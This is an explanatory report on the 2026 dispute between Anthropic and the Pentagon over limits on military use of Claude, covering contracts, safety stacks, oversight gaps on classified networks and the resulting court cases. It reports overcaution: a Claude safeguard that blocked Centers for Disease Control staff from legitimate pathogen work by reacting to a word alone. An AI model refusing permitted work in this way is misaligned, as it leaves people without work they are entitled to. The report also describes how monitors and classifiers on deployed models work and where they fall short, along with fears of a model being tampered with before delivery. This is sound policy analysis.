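# Who should enforce limits on government use of AI: developers, the executive or the law

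## Who can limit what a government does with AI

Governments buy artificial intelligence from private companies, and armies, intelligence agencies and police forces use it to sift intelligence, write software, plan operations and identify suspects. Some of these companies forbid certain uses. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Its customer, the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025), wanted a contract without those exceptions. The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which lets the department exclude that supplier. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a contract with the department the same day.

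A usage limit is a rule that forbids or restricts a particular use of an AI system, whoever sets it. The events of 2026 raised the question of whether a company's word and an agency's good faith are enough to uphold such limits, or whether the limits need a statute that courts can enforce.

One of Anthropic's two exceptions is mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale collection or analysis of data about a country's own people without suspicion of any particular person. Lawyers dispute its legal boundary, chiefly because American agencies buy commercially available information without a warrant. Such information is personal data, such as phone locations, that anyone can buy from data brokers. The other exception is fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

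A state that wants to watch or coerce its people has always needed many people to do the work, and some of them leak, stall or refuse. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of East Germany in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), where one percent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time secret police. A government that could give such work to AI would no longer have to rely on people who might resist. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI agents, where the humans in charge open investigations into their political enemies. Each agent might audit its taxpayer properly and have no way to find out why that person was chosen.

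### Where a limit can sit

A limit on a government's use of AI can be written into a contract, an agency's own policy or the law, or built into the model and the safeguards around it.

Developers attach usage policies to their models that bind customers by contract, though a large customer can negotiate its own terms. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January 2026, a strategy memorandum directed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days, according to Brianna Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. Such a clause, "all lawful uses" for short, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limit from the seller. The department had gone from accepting restrictions to adopting a policy against them in half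 a year. Developers can change their terms just as quickly. OpenAI deleted a ban on military use from its terms of service without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

Outsiders usually cannot read the contract or spot a breach of it. OpenAI has said that government rules bar it from publishing its full agreement because the system is classified, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the deal only by releasing the text. Even a seller that discovers a breach may have little recourse, because American procurement law, with limited exceptions, does not let a contractor end a contract when the government breaks it.

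A developer can also build limits into the product through a safety stack, the set of technical safeguards it runs around a model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, and either block a forbidden request or flag it for someone to examine later. Some developers also have engineers with security clearances work alongside the customer. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for classified work, had all of these safeguards, according to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a safety stack that OpenAI runs itself and a cloud-only deployment, which keeps the model off drones and other devices in the field.

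The developer has technical control of its safety stack, but the contract determines whether it may use that control freely. According to the blogger thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks fought over "all lawful uses" because they believed the phrase would legally bar a developer from designing its stack to refuse a request that was lawful and otherwise safe. Thezvi does not vouch for that reading, and OpenAI, which accepted the phrase, maintains that it keeps full discretion over its stack. If the reading is right, a developer cannot legally make its safety stack stricter than its contract allows.

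AI models also refuse legitimate requests. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, calls technology a crude instrument for controlling moral behaviour. It cites a Claude safeguard against bioweapons that blocked staff at the US Centers for Disease Control, who have good reason to study pathogens, because it reacted to the word alone. Filters also struggle to judge the purpose of a request, as Barak's tax audit example illustrates. Barak still expects safeguards to work against mass surveillance, because it requires many requests and the safeguards need not catch every one. That is plausible if the flags reach someone who wants to stop the surveillance.

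An agency can limit its own use of AI through internal policy, as the Pentagon does for autonomy in weapons with Directive 3000.09. Rosen points out that no statute backs the directive. The department can therefore rewrite it without Congress, though Rosen describes the process as lengthy. Officers, lawyers and inspectors inside the agency are best placed to notice a breach, but their superiors decide what to do about it. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could report an abuse without the secretary reassigning them.

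Law is harder to change. Congress can change a statute only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses. A court can also order an agency to stop a practice, whichever company's software it uses. But a court can act only on a case that somebody brings, and people don't sue over programmes they don't know about. Laws also have gaps, and sometimes the law itself permits the practice at issue. American agencies collected phone records nationwide for a decade under a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*. When a senator's office found that the Defense Intelligence Agency was buying location data from Americans' phones, the Pentagon answered that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

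### Why the seller may not see the use

A commercial customer's requests normally pass through servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can log and scan the requests and suspend the account. A classified network is closed to the public internet and to anyone without a clearance, and the government decides who may see its records. The developer learns only what its cleared staff learn, and they cannot share it with journalists or even most of their colleagues.

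How much the staff can see varies. Anthropic's engineers were able to monitor queries to Claude Gov, thezvi writes, but outsiders do not know whether the contract guaranteed this or the department merely allowed it. The difference matters in a dispute because the department can withdraw a permission whenever it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI concedes in its principles for national security partnerships that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. Windows on Theory warns that classified settings could make abuse much harder to detect, and that without the whistleblower Edward Snowden the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's excesses. In TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, expects the same opacity to hamper any outside study of what military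 AI does in war.

### Who should decide

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for the developer on 27 February 2026, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He argued that a private company can choose what to sell, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from somebody else. On this view, Anthropic was declining to do two things itself, rather than telling the military what to do. Amodei also argued that current models are too unreliable to pick targets without a human, and that their maker is a good judge of that because it knows its product. When the interviewer objected that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft, Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, and that aviation has never moved as fast as AI. Another argument is that developers are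 among the first to see problems the law has not dealt with. Governments could always buy bulk data, but it was of little use until AI could analyse it, so the law never dealt with the combination.

The Internet Governance Project goes further than Anthropic's chief, Amodei, and wants companies to have a larger role in governing AI, since their internal rules are often more detailed than a government's and arrive sooner. It acknowledges that a competitor that accepts a customer's terms can undercut a company that refuses them, so it wants laws that protect the refusing company from retaliation. According to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025), Amodei called for heavier regulation in a November 2025 television interview and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few company heads deciding the technology's future.

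The case for the executive starts from the fact that nobody elected Amodei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security" (quoted in Oreskovic 2026, *After Pentagon contract, OpenAI shifts to damage control mode*). The serious argument behind this is that voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war and can dismiss him, and both answer for a lost battle or an attack that nobody stopped. The law already binds them, and they need not delegate the job of obeying it to a vendor's code. Nobody can list in advance the emergencies in which a refusal would matter, and a commander who meets one in the middle of an operation has no time to renegotiate. If every seller set its own exceptions, what a soldier may do would depend on which firm had won the contract.

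OpenAI accepts much of this but keeps its own limits. Its partnership principles leave hard choices about force and privacy to governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) adds that the company does not and should not oversee the government, because that task belongs to elected officials and the public bodies set up for it.

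Daniel Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, argues that Congress should decide which uses of AI by the Pentagon are lawful, and that the Pentagon should keep final authority over lawful use. Castro, a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute, accepts that the Pentagon may buy what it likes and that Anthropic may decline to sell. He notes that contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely impose operating limits on what they supply. But he rejects a private settlement between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive. He argues that a limit one side can remove by contract pressure is a bargaining chip, whereas limits with a basis in law can become "stable expectations". If the government believes it needs a capability, he writes, it should argue for it openly in Congress, and the resulting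 rules should be clear to both the public and the companies.

Congress could set limits in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's editorial *The ‘secretary of war’ and a tech CEO shouldn’t be the only* asks Congress for binding rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* doubts that any contract could have prevented misuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* has the most detailed proposal, in which a statute would first prohibit a list of sensitive uses. An agency that wanted an exception would describe the system, its guardrails and its authorised users, and negotiate the terms with Congress. It would get the exception only if Congress passed an ordinary bill for that one deployment,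 and the prohibition would still apply to every other system.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks Congress should set the limits in the long run. "I actually do believe that it is Congress's job," he told CBS News, and he called a standing dispute between a company and the Pentagon untenable. But Congress is slow, and someone has to set limits in the meantime. The interviewer objected that if AI keeps accelerating, Congress will never catch up. Amodei answered that there is "only catching up once", because the issues are few and Congress need settle each of them only once. That depends on how many more such issues appear, and his own account of the pace of the technology gives some reason to expect more than two.

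### Two meanings of democratic backing

Nearly everyone in the dispute calls their own position democratic, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds that "democratic governments" must set the rules and that private companies acting alone should not. That phrase could refer to an elected president or to a Congress that passes a law. The ambiguity is usually harmless because the executive carries out what the legislature has enacted.

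An electoral mandate does not settle who should decide when the executive is the party to be limited. A secretary who rejects a seller's restriction on surveillance can truthfully claim such a mandate, but so can a legislator who wants to impose the same restriction by statute. Allowing "all lawful uses" does not resolve the conflict. Where Congress has passed no law, the agency decides, and where the law is unclear, the agency's own lawyers interpret it first, often in secret, and their interpretation is often final. The president can also veto a bill that would limit executive departments. The executive therefore has a stronger claim to overrule a company than to set the limits of its own power.

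Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, took the legislature's side in March 2026, just after the company had tightened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* and TechRadar both report the statement. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People's safety should not depend on trust in AI laboratories or in intelligence agencies.
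2. AI could make possible new kinds of surveillance that current law allows, so at present people do depend on such trust.
3. Legislation is slow, and waiting for it has a real cost.
4. Bypassing the democratic process on major decisions becomes a habit, and each exception makes the next one look more normal.
5. So the democratic process should close the gaps first, and the intelligence agencies should get access afterwards.

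Brown supported the new contract terms but thought them insufficient because, under the first premise, even a well-drafted clause leaves the public having to trust the two parties who signed it. The contestable step is weighing the third premise against the fourth. An official who thinks a rival power will not wait for Congress will consider delay much more harmful than Brown does. An official who thinks an elected president's contract is already part of the democratic process will not agree that it bypasses that process. The conclusion applies to intelligence agencies such as the NSA, not to the whole Pentagon. Brown and Amodei both want a statute, and both need a developer to withhold access until Congress passes one.

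### Six questions to put to any limit

A contract clause, a company's public pledge and an act of parliament are hard to compare directly, but six questions reveal the differences that matter in practice.

1. Who authorised the limit? A chief executive, an appointed official and a legislature could adopt the same rule word for word, but the people whom the rule protects can vote out only some of them.
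2. Can anyone see a breach? Inspectors, courts and sellers can act only on what they know, and on a classified network they may know very little.
3. What follows a breach? The answer may be nothing, an internal complaint, the loss of a service or a court order. A limit with no consequence attached depends entirely on the goodwill of the user.
4. How easily can someone drop the limit? A company can edit a web page in an afternoon, whereas repealing a statute takes a public vote.
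5. Whom does it bind? One developer's refusal leaves the agency free to buy from the next, and a rule for one department leaves the others alone. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, Barak notes, has nothing to do with the FBI or the immigration authorities.
6. How fast did it come? A good law that arrives years after the practice it forbids has protected nobody in between. OpenAI and the Pentagon reworked their surveillance terms within days of the first public criticism, where a legislature would ordinarily need months or years.

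## Anthropic's two restrictions and the Pentagon's demand to drop them

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest record of how the arrangement broke down is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in the company's favour. Its chronology relies largely on facts that the government did not dispute. Many of these come from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives, which the government's lawyers could have answered with evidence but did not. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation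 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

Anthropic reached the military through other companies. Amazon had handled classified material in its cloud for years before it invested billions in Anthropic. In 2024 Palantir, a software firm and established defence contractor, began offering Claude on systems that military and spy agencies already used. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) traces Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon to those partnerships. The department started using Claude Gov in March 2025 and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The $200 million contract followed in July 2025. The restrictions were in force throughout, and the district court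 found no sign that anyone at the department had treated them as a security risk.

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who became under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025, took over the department's AI work that August. SecurityWeek reported that Michael has said he then reviewed Anthropic's contracts and found the terms too restrictive. In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Michael and Amodei argued over those two by email and exchanged draft contract language.

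On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the "any lawful use" memorandum, which left Michael less room to compromise. One subsection included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Six days later, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The emails became public in the summer. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

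By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on 24 February. He brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his chief spokesman and the department's top lawyer, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the conversation under oath, and the government did not contest her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had plenty of other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest Claude was insecure. At the end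 he gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on the Thursday, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

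Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Its legal effect was narrower than his announcement, excluding Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. The letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Information, a technology news site, then published an internal memo in which Amodei had attacked both the department and OpenAI, whose own Pentagon deal had come on the day of Hegseth's order. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and described recent talks as productive. According to Fortune (2026), Michael answered on X that there was no active negotiation.

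### What the terms allowed, and the reasons for the two exceptions

Few restrictions remained. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, all on looser terms than a commercial customer would get. Amodei listed operational planning and simulation among Claude's existing uses. Officials said the military also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

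Amodei objected to weapons that choose their own targets because current models are too unreliable for the job, not as a matter of principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to American defence. In Shah (2026), *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, a person close to the company said that AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could lead to friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but Amodei said the department did not accept.

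The case against surveillance rested on the gap in the law that lets agencies buy Americans' data without a warrant and use AI to combine it into an account of each person's life. Existing law restricts some ways of collecting data but, as the person close to Anthropic told Shah, not the conclusions an AI system may draw from data an agency already holds. The words "all lawful uses" therefore did not reassure the company. Amodei pointed out to Michael that American law permits domestic surveillance, and complained that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

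The same person described both exceptions as judgements about product safety. That is right for weapons, since the reason for the restriction would disappear if Claude became reliable enough. It fits surveillance badly. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a fault in the product. But it mainly feared what a model that works well could do, and improving the model makes that danger worse. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave the reason more directly, calling mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". A developer has no special expertise on rights. It doesn't need any to decline the work, but it can't claim, as it can with weapons, that the customer should defer to its knowledge of the model.

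Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two exceptions would not have blocked anything the department wanted to do that week. Anthropic was not accusing the department of planning either use. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons at the Pentagon under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor, while Anthropic worried about misuse. The argument was about what each might do later, and a written limit is most useful when the parties expect the people in charge, or their intentions, to change.

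Anthropic often added that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. It had limited knowledge, for reasons that appear in the court record, and the department was better placed to know. The refusals that the department's lawyers repeatedly cited in court had happened at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude. Anthropic and its partners then adapted the model for the agency's work, and the district court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the result.

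### What Anthropic could see and control

Claude Gov had weaker safeguards than commercial Claude, whose safeguards can sometimes intervene in real time. A monitor on Claude Gov scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything or change how the model behaved.

Anthropic had almost no control over Claude after delivering it to the department or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the department then tested the model without Anthropic's supervision and decided whether to approve it. Once it was running, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A deployed Claude model does not change or degrade on its own, and nobody can patch it like an ordinary application. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department has to test and approve before it replaces the old one. Anthropic also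 told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The sworn evidence contradicts the blogger thezvi's account, in which Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries to Claude Gov. It deserves more weight because the government had strong reason to challenge it but produced no evidence against it. The district court concluded that the usage policy for the department was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

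Anthropic could not itself enforce its limits on a military customer. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile a million Americans, the company would have received no automatic alert. It might have heard about it from a contractor, a journalist or an employee with a clearance. It would then have had a claim for breach of contract, possibly against the contractor that had accepted its terms rather than against the department. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post written during the dispute, adds that contract lawsuits over classified actions are hard to bring because the company may be unable even to mention what happened.

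Anthropic still had some influence before and after delivery. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, although the customer's tests might reveal this and lead the customer to reject the model. After delivery, it could decline to supply the next version. That is a serious threat because models become outdated within months, but Anthropic could use it to punish a breach only if someone noticed the breach.

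The department's case for the risk label depended on the warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael made this warning in a four-page memo dated 2 March and repeated it in a sworn declaration on 17 March. In a second declaration a week later, he left it out and wrote only about the risks of model updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before handing it over.

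Anthropic could answer the charge of sabotage only by proving how little control it had. Its proof was good, but it also showed that the two restrictions depended entirely on the department's willingness to keep its word. The restrictions may still have had some effect, because government lawyers read contracts, and an officer who knows that a use breaks the terms may hesitate or ask for advice. The department's long effort to remove the restrictions from the contract suggests that its leaders expected people to obey them.

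### The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto

In his order of 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael alleged more specifically in his memo that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". When he had to explain that phrase in court, he cited a single meeting, on 4 December 2025.

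*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons meant it would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration's side recalled Amodei replying that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer paraphrased one defence official's account of the answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call "in real time" for permission to depart from a red line. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defence.

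In his own interviews, Michael describes something milder than a duty to telephone Anthropic first. He told reporters that he put scenarios to Anthropic one at a time. For the Chinese hypersonic missile, he said, the company answered, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." In Pirate Wires, he describes another scenario, in which hundreds of drones descend at night on a sleeping base and an AI system could shoot them down with a laser faster than any human. He says Anthropic granted an exception for that too. If the parties agree on an exception in advance, nobody at Anthropic has a say during the attack, as someone would if the military had to telephone first. The evidence for a duty to telephone is one side's memory of one conversation. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the chain of decision beyond its usage policy.

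If Amodei did suggest a phone call, a commander could have skipped it and still used the model, because Anthropic could not have known about the launch or stopped the software. The company would have had only the department's promise to ask and a possible lawsuit if the department broke it, whereas a veto in the ordinary sense lets one party prevent an act by refusing.

Michael's better argument was about uncertainty. "Exceptions doesn't work," he told reporters, because he could not predict everything the military might do with AI over the next 20 years. A senior administration official argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that there was a considerable grey area around both prohibitions, and that the department could not negotiate each use separately or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael also told Amodei that the department recognises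 no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which makes an exception for missile defence hard to define. After the August ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

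Any vague rule creates some of this uncertainty. Officers must already decide what counts as lawful, and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomy in weapons also needs interpreting. The contract changed who could dispute the interpretation. The department's lawyers are the first to interpret a statute, and a court may correct them. Under Anthropic's terms, a private company could also claim a breach and might decline to supply the next model. A general has reason to dislike that, even if the company can't interfere with the model already in use.

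The other evidence for a veto was a question that an Anthropic executive allegedly asked about the Maduro raid. According to the senior official quoted by Axios, the executive asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Albergotti reported that a Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising concerns and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The court could not tell from the government's files whether the alleged question was about Claude's performance, the law or the morality of the raid. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to prevent the use, and Amodei confirmed to the department that the company had no objection before the department imposed any penalty. If the official's account is accurate, it also fits the evidence that Anthropic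 had limited visibility into Claude's use, since the company had to ask Palantir whether its own model had been involved.

### Refusing to sell and controlling what is sold

Fortune (2026) reported Michael's commercial objection that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things". This objection conflates declining to supply something with controlling it after the sale. Anthropic could decline to supply something, but the evidence on Claude Gov shows that it could not control what it had sold. Its usage policy, a condition of sale, still applied after delivery but gave the company only a legal claim.

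The department had accepted that condition for as long as it had used Claude. It now wanted new terms, as it was entitled to. Astral Codex Ten argues that a military which finds such clauses intolerable should not sign contracts containing them, and should buy elsewhere if a seller insists. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in February that the solution was "to cancel the contract". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the department's systems if it wanted another supplier. In his refusal he promised to keep the models available during a changeover on the broad terms already offered, and on 5 March he offered them at nominal cost, with support from engineers. A company that wanted to control operations would have had little reason to make it easier for the customer to leave.

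But in February 2026 the Pentagon could not easily leave Anthropic, because Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," a defence official told Axios before the meeting with Hegseth. A refusal by a sole supplier, unlike one by any of several equal suppliers, can deprive a government of a capability, at least for a while, and during that time declining a sale becomes closer to dictating terms. This is the strongest point on the Pentagon's side, but it weakened quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed to bring its model Grok into classified systems, and OpenAI followed on 27 February. (Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, held stock in xAI, according to The Next Web.) Once the department had other suppliers, Anthropic's two restrictions applied only to Claude, and the department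 could take the forbidden work elsewhere if the new contracts allowed it.

### The threat to compel

The Defense Production Act offered the department a way to keep using Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the president require a company to accept and prioritise contracts necessary for national defence. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim this time was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards".

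It is uncertain whether the law reaches that far, and experts disagreed about it in February. An order to make a different product, against the maker's judgement about its safety, is much less familiar than an order to deliver more of an existing one. One defence consultant suggested that Anthropic could argue in court that Claude Gov was custom software, not the sort of commercial product the act covers. The department dropped the threat, The Decoder reported, so no court considered the question. The possibility of such an order is still a serious weakness in relying on developers to enforce limits, because a company can withhold a product only while it is free to refuse, and the government has at least an arguable power to take that freedom away.

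Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The district court later reasoned in much the same way. The two beliefs are compatible, because an army may depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts and have good reason to worry about that dependence, but the remedies conflict. A department that believed Anthropic might tamper with its models would hardly want to force the company to build it a new one, or to keep the existing models in its systems for six more months, as Hegseth's own order provided.

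### The government returns for Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a programme to use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports that the court cited, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies' spending and management, was preparing rules for using the model around the same time, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it.

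By then a preliminary order from the California court had suspended the penalties in that case, while the parallel designation still kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts. Officials could therefore deal with the company but were not obliged to. Even if searching a network for weaknesses is less dangerous than planning a strike, a suspected saboteur would be an odd choice for the work, because the results show where the government is most exposed. The district court noted that the government had submitted no evidence to explain the apparent inconsistency.

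Agencies' access to Mythos was unsteady. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agency technology chiefs complained in June that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain and use the model. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to a version called Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These limits also restricted government use of AI, and the executive could tighten or relax them without asking Anthropic or Congress.

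At the start of September, a few days after the California ruling, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in an interview that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

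## The court rulings on the Pentagon's penalties

Anthropic sued the Department of War twice on 9 March 2026 because Secretary Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Congress had assigned all challenges under one of them to a single court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. In September, a divided panel of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes, but the courts reached opposite conclusions about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

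### Two statutes and two courts

The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2011. Lawfare recounts that Congress enacted it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The secretary can use section 3252 to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology more generally.

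| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
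| What must happen first | The secretary consults procurement officials and explains to committees of Congress which milder measures he considered | The agency head notifies committees of Congress, and gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but may postpone the supplier's notice if national security urgently requires it |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

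Section 3252 does not require the secretary to warn the supplier. Lin presumed that Congress left out a warning requirement because most adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. Congress relied on internal checks instead, and the Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Anthropic received notice under both laws on 4 March. Its San Francisco suit also challenged President Trump's order that every agency stop using its products, and Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do business with it. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking all these measures while the case continued. PBS reported that the administration then removed the risk labels she had blocked and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the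 western states, but did not ask it to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation, with evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The panel refused on 8 April. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing how the military obtains vital AI during an armed conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly. Because the section 4713 designation remained in force, contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, even though Lin had blocked the other designation.

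Under questioning in San Francisco, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Mondaq, the department gave assurances that military contractors could use Claude for their other customers. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, provided Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the project.

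### Judge Lin's judgment for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. She began with the claim that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

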